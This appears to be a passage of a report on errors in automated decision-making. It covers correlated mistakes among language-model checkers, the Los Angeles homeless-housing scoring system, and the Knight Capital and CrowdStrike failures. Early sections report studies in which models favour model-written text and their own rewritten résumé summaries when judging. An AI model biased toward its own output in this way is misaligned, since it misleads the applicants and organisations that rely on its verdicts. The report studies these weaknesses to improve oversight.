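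Some published figures probably exaggerate how much models share each other's errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were worth only about 1.6 independent evaluations, but the calculation includes agreement on right answers, which is expected of good models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But every sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and the human range comes from different questions.

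### Is a better model a better checker?

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two answers to a prompt. On 400 pairs from a standard test, the models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the same as in the invented example. The models made so few errors that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68. On 300 pairs from a test about safety, the models were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60.

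Five small models whose parameters anyone can download were right on only 66% of the pairs in the standard test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. The table uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a leading model made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and got 80 wrong. The checker objects whenever its own answer differs from the leading model's. For error rates p and q and error correlation ρ, the chance that both models are wrong is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

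| Checker | Wrong decisions it objects to | Correct decisions it objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary independent model, 92% accurate | 74 | 74 |
| Another leading model, 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| Small model, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The other leading model is right 92% of the time but catches only 40% of the errors. The small model catches more, but somebody would have to read 348 objections to find 44 errors, and 348 decisions picked at random would contain about 28. An agency with little staff time should probably use the leading model, since half of its objections are justified. If missing an error would be very harmful, the small model's objections may be worth reading as well.

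Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that majority voting was most accurate when it mixed leading and small models. Their detailed results support this only for the safety pairs. In the standard test, the three leading models alone reached 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the mixture.

A checker's ability also limits which systems it can reliably check. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others against its own answers overrated less accurate models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked down correct answers that differed from its own wrong ones. An organisation that keeps an old model to check a new, more accurate one should expect the old model to reject many correct answers.

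A second system may make the same errors as the first even if it is a different type of software. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev. The study could not establish why, but the criteria may have left out conventions that the human raters took for granted. If so, the organisation needs to rewrite its criteria, because another checker using the same ones will probably make the same errors.

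### Models prefer text that models wrote

Another weakness that models share is a preference for model-written text, which affects organisations that use AI both to write documents and to check them. In the experiments in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin reanalysed the data from the final version in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) and reported that all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time. Human judges chose them only 36% of the time.

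Żatuchin's analysis suggests that using one company's model to write and another's to check would not do much to avoid this. He measured how far each model favoured its own descriptions, after allowing for how much all the models favoured those descriptions and how much that model favoured AI-written text in general. The extra preference was about two percentage points, and it may well have been zero. The data could not reveal a preference much smaller than four points, but even that would be small compared with the models' shared preference for AI-written text.

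In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found a similar bias using 2,245 résumés from before AI writing tools were common. They had models rewrite only the opening summary, then choose between their own version and the applicant's. They defined the bias as how often a model chose its own version minus how often it chose the applicant's. After adjusting for measurable features of the text, the bias was between 67% and 82% in most of the larger models. A bias of 82% means that a model picks its own summary about 91% of the time. Models were less consistent when choosing between their own summary and another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, while GPT-4o showed no steady preference.

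Some of this may still be a preference for better writing, since the adjustment covers only what the researchers could measure. They also collected human judgements of quality, but from only 18 people, who each compared 30 pairs.

Xu and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance. Separately, they tried combining its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These remedies reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. Even a 63% reduction would only lower a bias of 82% to about 30%, at which the model would still choose its own summary 65% of the time. Żatuchin cites another study in which rewriting both texts in the same style reduced models' preference for their own work by a third to a half.

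The Star reports that many companies seemed unaware of the problem, although some recruiting firms asked the researchers for advice after the résumé study. In error correction, a checker may rate a fluent but mistaken note above a caseworker's clumsy but accurate one. An organisation can avoid much of this risk by having the checker compare each date, amount and name with the original documents, a task in which style should matter less than in judging which text is better.

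### How much work does an automated reviewer leave for people?

These experiments had answer keys. In an office, somebody has to investigate each objection to find out whether it is right, so a checker's false alarms take up staff time.

Suppose an agency runs a checker over 5,000 decisions that its staff have already approved. The checker flags 300 decisions, and investigation shows that 45 of them contain errors the staff had missed. The other 255 are false alarms, affecting about 5% of the correct decisions. At 15 minutes each, the 300 investigations take 75 hours, or an hour and 40 minutes for every error found. That is a good use of time if the errors leave people without housing, but not if they are misspelt street names.

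The agency can estimate how many errors both its staff and the checker missed by again taking a random sample, this time of the 4,700 decisions the checker did not object to. If it examines 300 and finds three errors, there are probably about 47 among the 4,700, and the checker has found roughly half of what the staff missed. With only three errors in the sample, the true number could be much higher or lower.

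A cheaper test is to give the checker errors of the main system that people have already found, and count how many it catches. This directly measures how far the two systems' errors overlap, which a supplier's general accuracy figure does not. The result will probably overstate how well the checker performs, because the errors people have found tend to be the easier ones to catch.

### Does the frame problem still hold?

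Salovaara and colleagues argued in 2019 that machine learning did not solve the frame problem. They reasoned that a model needed a lot of data to learn even a limited task such as reading X-rays, and could not form new concepts by itself or work out which rules applied in an unexpected situation.

General-purpose models have made much of this out of date. In Kohli's experiment, the models worked from a short written instruction rather than rules for each kind of sentence. A current model that accepts images would very probably recognise, without a special filter, the wooden toy that the Danish signature model mistook for a signed document. Given Stanford's vaccine list and a staff directory, such a model could probably also have detected that almost all the residents were missing from the list. We can no longer assume that software will fail in situations its designers did not foresee.

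Models still fail on some cases without any warning sign, as when all nine of Kohli's models agreed on a wrong answer. This is a better reason for caution than the 2019 claim. One could defend that claim by counting everything in a model's training data as something its designers supplied, but it would then be of little use for predicting which cases a model will get wrong.

A more capable model also cannot make up for missing information. In the example of the blocked washing machine purchase, a more capable model using the bank's outdated records will still find a large purchase far from home. It may infer that the customer has moved, but it cannot confirm this without new evidence, such as a phone call to her or the delivery address on the order. A simple program that looks up the delivery address could be a better checker than a more capable model that has only the bank's records.

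F-Secure's partner was likewise useful because it had its own samples. Other organisations can get new evidence by running a program instead of having a second model read it, or by comparing a claimant's declared income with tax records. When choosing a checker, they should ask what evidence it will have that the main system lacked.

Organisations also have to decide what to do when new evidence contradicts several models. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with a check that used a different procedure. This changed the panel's decision only where the vote was close, which was the case for 199 of the panel's 569 errors in the main test. On the other 370, too many models agreed on the wrong answer for one vote to change the result. If tax records show that an agency has used the wrong income, the agency should therefore hold the decision for a person to examine,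 even if six models have approved it.

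## Why can separate routines that each work produce wrong decisions together?

No record shows how badly a person needs a home, so homeless services in Los Angeles interview people, turn their answers into a score and use the score to help decide who gets housing. Several organisations share this work, and even if each does its part competently, someone who should have got an apartment may not get one.

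Virginia Eubanks investigated the system for her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. In 2019 Naveena Karusala and three colleagues published a study of the case workers who collect its data and use its scores. Pääkkönen draws on both to argue that the software's limits explain only some of the wrong decisions, and that others happened because the people around the software did the same job in different ways.

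### From survey to apartment

Before the system existed, applicants faced long queues, and each agency assessed need in its own way. The system was supposed to be more efficient and to base decisions on real need. It focused on chronically homeless people, who tend to have more complicated needs and greater health risks than other homeless people. According to CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of a three-year research project on the survey, Los Angeles first tried the system in the Skid Row area, and all eight of its service areas had adopted it by 2014.

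Suppose a woman has lived on the street for four years and needs permanent housing. Her application goes through four steps:

1. A case worker takes her through a standard survey. It includes questions about her use of emergency health care, drug abuse and violent behaviour.
2. A program gives each answer a fixed number of points, adds them up and puts her in one of three classes. A low score means she needs no help with housing, a middle score means limited support and a rent subsidy, and a high score means permanent housing.
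3. If she scores high, a second program looks for a free apartment for which she is eligible.
4. Staff in her part of the city decide whether to admit her.

A small difference in score can decide who is offered subsidised housing. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People Experiencing Homelessness Lower Priority Scores* (2023) quotes Marc Tousignant of the housing non-profit Enterprise Community Partners as saying that among equally eligible people, "the top score is going to get the offer".

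### One applicant, two scores

Some agencies interviewed applicants in formal surroundings, while others interviewed them in overnight shelters, where applicants already knew the staff and were more willing to talk about sensitive matters. Pääkkönen writes that, as a result, the same person could get a low score at one agency and a high score at another.

The woman in the example has good reason to be careful with a stranger, because the survey asks about drugs and violence and the system shared its data with 168 organisations, including the police. If she denies taking drugs, she protects herself from the police but loses points. The program counts her "no" like anyone else's, because it has no information about how well she knew the interviewer. She may not realise that her caution lowered her score, since The Markup reports that applicants are not supposed to learn that they are being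 scored.

Case workers knew about the problem, and told Karusala and her colleagues that a score's accuracy was "actually dependent on building rapport", which takes time. CESTTRR questioned 45 people from 18 agencies in 2020, and 52% named clients' trust as a serious challenge in using the survey. The two findings are not fully independent, because Phebe Vayanos and Eric Rice worked on both studies.

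### One score, two decisions

Staff in different areas also disagreed about what a high score meant. In some areas, it more or less meant that the applicant got an apartment. In others, staff took it as a sign that the applicant could not live independently, and refused them housing. Someone who is very ill may indeed struggle to keep a home without help, but the system was meant to find permanent housing for these people, so the refusals contradicted its purpose.

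The table combines the two kinds of variation for the woman in the example.

| Interview | Area that treats a high score as a claim to housing | Area that treats it as inability to live alone |
|---|---|---|
| With a stranger, giving a middle score | Limited support | Limited support |
| With a shelter worker she knows, giving a high score | Permanent housing | Refusal |

Her needs never change, but she gets the right result in only one case out of four.

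Repairing one routine alone can leave more people without help. Imagine 100 applicants like her, 25 in each cell of the table, and enough apartments for all of them. At first, 25 get permanent housing, 25 get a refusal and 50 get limited support. Then every agency learns to interview as well as the shelter, and all 100 applicants score high. Now 50 get permanent housing, and the number refused doubles to 50.

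Pääkkönen argues that even perfectly uniform interviews would have left the decisions inconsistent, because areas used the scores differently. He does not say how many applicants this affected.

Even an offer did not always lead to a home. Some areas gave high scorers a voucher towards the rent of a private apartment, but many landlords did not want homeless tenants. An applicant could therefore get through scoring, matching and admission and still be living on the street.

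### Groups of linked routines

Kremser and Schreyögg (2016), in *The Dynamics of Interrelated Routines*, explain why people who work on the same task can know so little about each other's work. They call a group of routines that contribute to one task a cluster. The organisation specifies in advance what starts each routine, what its main steps are and what result it must deliver, so staff can do their own part and ignore how others do theirs. In a photo laboratory, for example, the person who prints the pictures does not need to know how a colleague developed the film, as long as it arrives properly developed.

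This arrangement saves time, but it also makes the cluster hard to change, because the routines come to fit each other closely over the years. A new routine may be better in itself but still not worth adopting, because everybody who depends on the old one would have to adjust. Kremser and Schreyögg call these disadvantages misfit costs. People keep varying how they carry out a single routine, but misfit costs limit which changes become part of the whole cluster.

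They illustrated the theory with CEWE, a European photo-processing company that had to adapt to digital photography in the 1990s. They found that the adoption of new technology depended largely on how well it fitted existing production routines. Their 64 interviews took place in 2012 and 2013, so people were recalling events from well over a decade earlier. The case also doesn't involve automated decisions about people. Pääkkönen applied the theory to Los Angeles.

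The score connects the routines. The case worker has finished when the survey is complete, the program when it has calculated the score, and the admission staff when they have dealt with the applicant. The case worker can see that she asked every question, a programmer can confirm that the program added the points correctly, and a manager can confirm that the new tenant was eligible. All three checks will pass even if a much sicker applicant hid her illness and so never reached the top of the list.

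A shelter worker may know that a woman is sicker than her answers suggest, but her score can't reflect this. Case workers in different positions told Karusala and her colleagues that they struggled to explain to each other how they understood the scores.

The Los Angeles case does not fit the theory perfectly. Kremser and Schreyögg describe people who vary their methods but deliver a dependable result. In Los Angeles the result was always a number, but its meaning depended on the interview. Admission staff would have noticed a missing score, but they could not tell when an applicant's fear of answering had made a score too low.

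### What counts as a correct result?

An organisation can't count its errors until people agree on what an error is. Some case workers in Los Angeles treated the score as the truth about an applicant's need, while others who knew the applicant well thought it was wrong. Pääkkönen suggests that people in other positions could not see how much had depended on the interview.

Suppose the woman in the example gets a middle score and the shelter worker objects. A programmer could reply that the score is correct because it follows from her answers. The shelter worker could say it is wrong because those answers were false. An official who knows that she found a room with her sister last week might still call the outcome correct. The three are using different standards, so more data about the software would not settle the argument.

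The CESTTRR researchers first agreed on a standard with service providers, officials and people who had been homeless. They defined vulnerability as the likelihood of adverse events, such as jail, a hospital stay, a psychiatric hold or death, which they could find in county records. By this standard, the old score was not much better than a random guess. It was also biased, because Black and Latino applicants generally got lower scores than white ones even when they were more likely to suffer such events.

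This supports the case workers who distrusted the score. It also shows a limit of relying on their judgement about individual applicants. A case worker may recognise that one person's score is too low, but she would need records of thousands of people to learn that the scores are nearly worthless as predictions.

The standard can miss someone who suffers alone in a tent, because the records may show no harm to a person who never reaches a hospital or jail. Agreeing on who is most vulnerable also does not settle who should get which kind of housing. The researchers point out that some very vulnerable people may do well with less support, while some people with lower scores may need permanent housing.

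### Should everybody do the work in the same way?

A study of NASA suggests that organisations should not respond to problems like those in Los Angeles by standardising all the work around an algorithm. Nicholas Berente and colleagues (2016) examined how NASA coped with a new enterprise information system, software that a whole organisation shares for its administration. According to Pääkkönen's summary of their argument, the work stayed stable because staff adapted their routines to make up for the system's faults. Forcing everyone to work exactly as the software's design required would have removed this protection.

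One possible reason that variation helped at NASA but did harm in Los Angeles is that people can only compensate for faults they can see. An administrator who finds that an expense she entered has gone to the wrong budget knows that something needs fixing. An interviewer in Los Angeles may never learn how her way of asking questions affected an applicant's chances, because another organisation makes the decision later.

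The Los Angeles score ranks people against each other, which probably matters too. If staff at one shelter are unusually good at getting honest answers, their clients move ahead of equally needy people elsewhere. Good work can therefore make the overall result less fair if only some agencies do it. By contrast, a local workaround for a fault in an accounting system need not put anyone else at a disadvantage.

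Pääkkönen mentions a third possibility, from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. The theory predicts that organisations should highly standardise the work around technical processes that are simple but tightly connected and leave people little chance to intervene. The scoring fits this description, since the program turns answers into a class without anyone intervening. Pääkkönen proposes that researchers test whether the prediction holds for automated decisions in public administration.

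Pääkkönen also draws two hypotheses from Kremser and Schreyögg. Where old and central routines fit together tightly, automation may cause more errors, because the routines adapt badly to a change from above. But staff there may also recognise errors more easily, because they are more likely to agree on what a correct decision is. He leaves both hypotheses for other researchers to test, and his article does not show which effect is stronger.

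In Los Angeles, asking what to standardise is more useful than arguing for or against standardisation in general. If every applicant had to talk to a stranger in an office, the scores would be easier to compare, but they would be too low for everyone with something to hide. OrgCode, the company that developed the survey, told communities in December 2020 to phase it out. According to CESTTRR, one of OrgCode's reasons was that communities did not administer the survey as intended.

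CESTTRR's advice sets some fixed conditions but leaves case workers some freedom. It says they should not use the survey at a first meeting and should find a private place when they can. They should read the questions word for word until they are comfortable enough to make small changes. To help applicants feel safe, they should also ask whether the applicant would like someone else to do the interview, and offer a break after difficult questions. But there is little to gain from letting each area decide for itself what a high score entitles someone to.

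### When everybody relies on somebody else

When several people divide up work, each has a chance to catch errors but also a reason not to look for them. Lichtner, Karanasios and Iannacci (*Walking the line*, 2023) studied this in a large British hospital where doctors, nurses and pharmacists use a shared electronic system for prescribing and giving medicines. They interviewed staff and patients and observed work on eight wards. They use "mindful" to mean questioning the information on the screen.

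Staff may leave the questioning of a decision to a colleague or to a later moment. For example, a doctor might accept a dose because a pharmacist will check it. The pharmacist might accept it because the doctor has seen the patient, and the nurse might accept it because two people have already approved it. Each has a reasonable excuse, but the wrong dose can still reach the patient.

Adding checkers can let more errors through if each one relies on the others. Suppose three people check the same work and their misses are independent. If each catches 60% of errors, only 6.4% get past all three. If each relaxes because of the other two and catches only 20%, about 51% get through, compared with 40% for one person working alone and catching 60%.

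Routine work does not always make people careless. Lichtner and colleagues note that someone who knows a drug's usual dose will notice an unusual one, and that system design, personal experience and the situation can each encourage or discourage questions. Their case study covers one hospital and was meant to develop a theory, so it cannot show how often staff rely on each other too much.

In Los Angeles, too, people may be tempted to rely on each other to catch errors. A case worker may record an answer she doubts because someone else will review the case before anyone gets an apartment. The reviewers may trust the score because a trained case worker asked the questions. Giving one person the job of comparing the score with what the interviewer knows would do more than asking each of them to be more careful.

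### Bringing the knowledge together

Case conferences let staff make this comparison. Workers with different roles meet to discuss difficult cases and agree on how to interpret the applicants' scores. The shelter worker can explain that the woman lied about her health because she was afraid, and the housing staff can explain why a particular building would not suit her.

The conferences have limits. Staff who disagreed about a score had to persuade each other, so an applicant with an articulate case worker may do better than an equally needy one whose case worker says little. Conferences also help only the applicants whom staff discuss, and an applicant whose score is wrongly low may never come up if nobody finds the score surprising. Nor does a conference in one area resolve differences with staff in another area who interpret high scores differently. Eubanks argued that aligning the areas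 would probably take intervention from above and a lot of resources.

Better access to records can help a meeting of this kind. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a committee that explored data in its weekly discussions with a tool the researchers had designed for it through interviews, workshops and observation of its work. Such a tool gives every member the same records, but it cannot supply information that a frightened applicant left out. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), a study carried out with the City of Toronto, therefore looks at how front-line workers' data practices depend on each other, as well as the AI tools that use the resulting data.

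Organisations could also look for disagreement on purpose. An agency might choose 100 applicants at random each year and have someone the applicants trust interview them again. If 30 moved into a higher class, the agency would know that the first interviews were missing a lot, including in cases that nobody had thought difficult. It would need the applicants' consent and would have to allow for changes in their circumstances between the interviews.

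### What has changed in Los Angeles

Los Angeles has replaced the survey with the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT), which came out of the CESTTRR project and has 19 questions instead of 35. According to Los Angeles County's *A Path to Equity* (2025), the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint city and county agency, planned to train staff during 2025 and have them switch to the new survey as they finished. The training, which covers how to build rapport before the interview, was still going on in April 2026, when *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) advertised full-day courses.

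CESTTRR reports that the new scoring improved a measure of accuracy by 11% and reduced measured bias from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black applicants and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino applicants. But the researchers calculated these figures by reweighting answers to the old survey. They then reworded most of the questions, hoping for franker answers. Their pilot, with 18 case managers and 49 clients, tested whether people found the new survey acceptable, not whether it predicted harm. The researchers recommend checking the data regularly. Los Angeles County says that LAHSA and a partner organisation, Arc4Justice, planned to evaluate how people experience the survey and whether the scores are fairer.

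Neither part of that evaluation would show whether two areas still draw opposite conclusions from the same score. CESTTRR addresses this in its advice, which recommends giving priority to people with higher scores, setting no minimum score for eligibility, and using further information to choose the kind of housing. This is reasonable, but using further information brings back human judgement, so areas may still judge differently.

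LAist reports that the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) has replaced separate spreadsheets with a live database of temporary shelter beds, which it planned to use to match people with beds automatically.

LAHSA is losing control of the system. On 11 June 2026, the federal housing department announced that it would suspend the agency's funding, citing reports of mismanagement and possible fraud (LAHSA, *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System*, 2026). The city and the county then made rival bids to run the database and the matching system (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. city and county remain at odds over who will run key homeless systems*, 2026). City leaders complain that the city spends hundreds of millions of dollars on housing without enough say over who lives in it (Fox LA, *LA County to take over key homelessness program functions amid LAHSA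 scrutiny*, 2026).

A federal judge approved a settlement on 16 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *LA County Housing Department Takes Lead on Los Angeles Homelessness Response* (2026) sets out the settlement's timetable, under which the county's homelessness department will take over the database and the matching system by the end of December 2027.

The dispute was mostly about money and oversight, and a new manager will not automatically make the decisions more consistent. LAHSA was already responsible for the matching system across the region. In *Control of LA's federal homeless money is about to change* (2026), Gerda points out that the deal does not by itself change which non-profits provide shelter, outreach and housing, so many of the same people will probably keep interviewing applicants. Before the handover, the county could send the same 20 anonymised cases to staff in all eight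 areas, ask what they would offer each applicant, and begin by looking into any cases where the answers differed.

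## What happens when errors spread faster than people can respond?

Homeless services in Los Angeles can discuss an applicant before anyone offers her an apartment. A trading program can place thousands of wrong orders before anyone has finished reading the first warning. When an error repeats this fast, a simple relation gives a rough idea of the harm:

harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop)

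Suppose a faulty program sends out 200 wrong bills a minute. Staff notice after 25 minutes and need another five to switch it off, so about 6,000 customers get a wrong bill. Switching it off twice as fast would spare only 500 of them, while noticing twice as fast would spare 2,500.

The rate is rarely constant, and the relation leaves out any harm that continues after the program stops. For example, a customer who has paid a wrong bill is out of pocket until the company refunds her.

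### Tight coupling

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished between loosely and tightly coupled systems. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order of the work or use another method, and they may happen to have spare staff or supplies. In a tightly coupled system, the steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, and the only buffers are those the designers built in. One failure can therefore reach the next part of the system before anyone can intervene.

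A tray of paper payment orders on a clerk's desk acts as a buffer, although nobody designed it as one. If the clerk finds a mistake in the first order, she can check the others before they are paid. A company that replaces the tray with software that pays each order on arrival saves a day, but by the time someone finds a mistake, the other orders may already have been paid.

Perrow's other factor was complexity. *Normal Accidents*, a summary on the US health agency AHRQ's patient-safety site, PSNet, says that in a complex system no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. According to Salovaara and colleagues, Perrow recommended loosening the coupling of complex systems wherever possible. This is easier with software than with many of the systems he studied. A software company can usually delay an update for an hour, but the operators of a nuclear plant cannot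 delay the build-up of heat in a reactor core.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it made millions of unintended trades, on which it eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

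Knight sent orders to the stock exchanges through a program called SMARS, which divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

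In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it used the same flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required one to.

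On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS.

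Knight had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody had the job of judging what they meant.

### What did each minute cost?

Dividing Knight's $460 million loss by 45 minutes gives an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The actual losses depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares, and the fault spread to more servers while staff were trying to repair it.

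| When Knight stops the orders | Approximate loss at the average rate |
|---|---|
| Before the market opens, after reading the emails | None |
| 5 minutes after the opening | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million |
| 45 minutes, as happened | $460 million |

Noticing the problem took very little of the 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring program did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

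Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left it mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, so more customer orders triggered the fault.

The servers with the new code were working correctly, but the team sensibly suspected that code because the system had failed on the day it went into use. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They could have disconnected it without knowing the cause of the failure.

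In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the period and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors paid too much and some paid too little. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on the exchanges.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells organisations a security program, the Falcon sensor, which runs on each computer and gets frequent small updates on what suspicious behaviour to look for. On 19 July 2024 one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

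According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the failure occurred because the definition of one type of update listed 21 pieces of information for the sensor to compare with a pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every test and every earlier update of this type used a wildcard for the 21st item. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look at the missing item.

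One of two new patterns released on 19 July required a particular value in item 21. CrowdStrike's automatic validator checked the pattern against the definition, which listed 21 items, and passed it. The sensor then tried to read item 21, which did not exist. Because the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

Nobody had checked the definition against what the sensor supplied. The validator relied on the same wrong number as the update, so it could not have caught this error. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of four earlier updates among the company's reasons for trusting the new ones. That success was weak evidence, because none of the four had used the faulty part.

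CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. On average, nearly 109,000 computers crashed for every minute it was available. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were not affected.

### Why did withdrawing the update not restore the computers?

A computer needed an internet connection to receive the corrected file, and many crashed again during start-up before they could download it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised people to restart the machine, preferably on a wired network, which would connect faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to start Windows in its restricted "safe mode" and delete the faulty file by hand (GeekWire, *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*). Computers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key, which the person at the keyboard might not have.

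How long this kind of repair takes depends on how many people are available. If a hospital has 3,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians who need 15 minutes for each, the work takes about 38 hours without a break. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, three days after the failure.

By 24 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the number a week earlier. By 29 July it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they make the recovery of the crashed machines look faster than it was.

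For such failures, the relation therefore also needs a term for repair time. The number of computers that crashed depended on how long CrowdStrike's update was available, but the harm from each crash depended on how long the owner waited for a repair. If CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update in half the time, fewer computers would have crashed, but an airline with a crashed check-in system would still have had to repair it by hand.

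### Would F-Secure's safeguards have prevented it?

F-Secure does similar work and also sends out new rules several times a day, so its precautions are a useful comparison.

| Safeguard | F-Secure, in the 2019 study | CrowdStrike, with the faulty update of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tested new rules by hand and automatically | Ran an automatic validator on each update, but stress-tested only a sample of each new type |
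| Trial without blocking | Ran some rules in soft mode | Sent out this update to collect data on possible new attack techniques |
| Release in stages | Not among the 20 operations the researchers listed | Used for new versions of the sensor, but not for these updates |
| Quick repair | Patched rules that blocked safe content | Withdrew the update after 78 minutes |
| Review afterwards | Required post-mortems after significant escalations | Published a root-cause analysis and hired two outside firms to review the code |

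Soft mode would not have helped. It only stops the software from acting on a wrong verdict, and CrowdStrike's update crashed the computer before the sensor could reach a verdict. A test like F-Secure's would have caught the fault if it ran the actual rule on a complete copy of the product, because the test computer would have crashed.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor gradually, trying them on its own computers before giving them to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the small updates, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code. A mistake could do as much damage in either, though the distinction may make sense to a programmer.

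### Releasing to a few machines first

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group of machines, often called a canary, waits, and extends it to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Staging the release reduces the rate of harm because a fault can reach only a few machines while people are still discovering it.

If CrowdStrike had caught the fault when the update had reached 1% of the 8.5 million computers, 85,000 would have crashed, about as many as crashed every 47 seconds on average during the actual release. If it had caught the fault at 10%, 850,000 would have crashed. These figures assume that the fault would have affected the same share of each group of computers that received the update.

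Since the failure, CrowdStrike has begun running canary tests on its small updates and releasing them to successive groups of computers, waiting after each stage. It also lets customers decide where and when to install them, so a hospital can update half of the computers on each ward a few hours after the others. These changes are sensible, but the company described them 18 days after the failure, too early to show how many bad updates they would catch.

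A staged release can miss a fault if nothing triggers it during the stages. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the stock exchange's programme had not started yet, so the flagged orders that triggered the fault did not arrive until 1 August. CrowdStrike's four earlier updates of the same type would have passed any number of stages, because none of them used item 21.

Rare faults can also go undetected. If a fault crashes one computer in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one crash among 85,000 computers is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^85,000, or about 57%. Even if a crash occurs, someone has to distinguish it from the crashes that happen on an ordinary day. A crashed machine may also send no report, so the company needs to count machines that stop reporting as well as those that report a problem.

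Releasing updates in stages also delays protection. If each of three stages lasts an hour, the last customers are protected from a new attack three hours later than they could have been. CrowdStrike sends small updates because attacks move quickly, but it could have used shorter stages for urgent ones. This fault crashed computers soon after they received it, so even a ten-minute stage limited to 1% of customers would probably have exposed it.

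### Limits that stop the system automatically

A stopping limit halts a system when a measure of its activity exceeds a set value. It reduces the time taken to notice a problem and to stop the system, since nobody has to read a warning or decide what to do.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. After 45 minutes, the firm held about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and owed about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. Together these positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, a rate at which the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

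Knight may have had a reason for leaving the limit unconnected. The account held positions from several sources, and if a limit halts trading on a busy but normal morning, people will get annoyed and raise it or switch it off. The SEC mentions a better check, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A router that divides up orders should never send out more shares than customers asked for, so this check would seldom stop legitimate trading.

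A limit can also measure the wrong thing. Knight had a control that kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price on offer. It could not stop large numbers of orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

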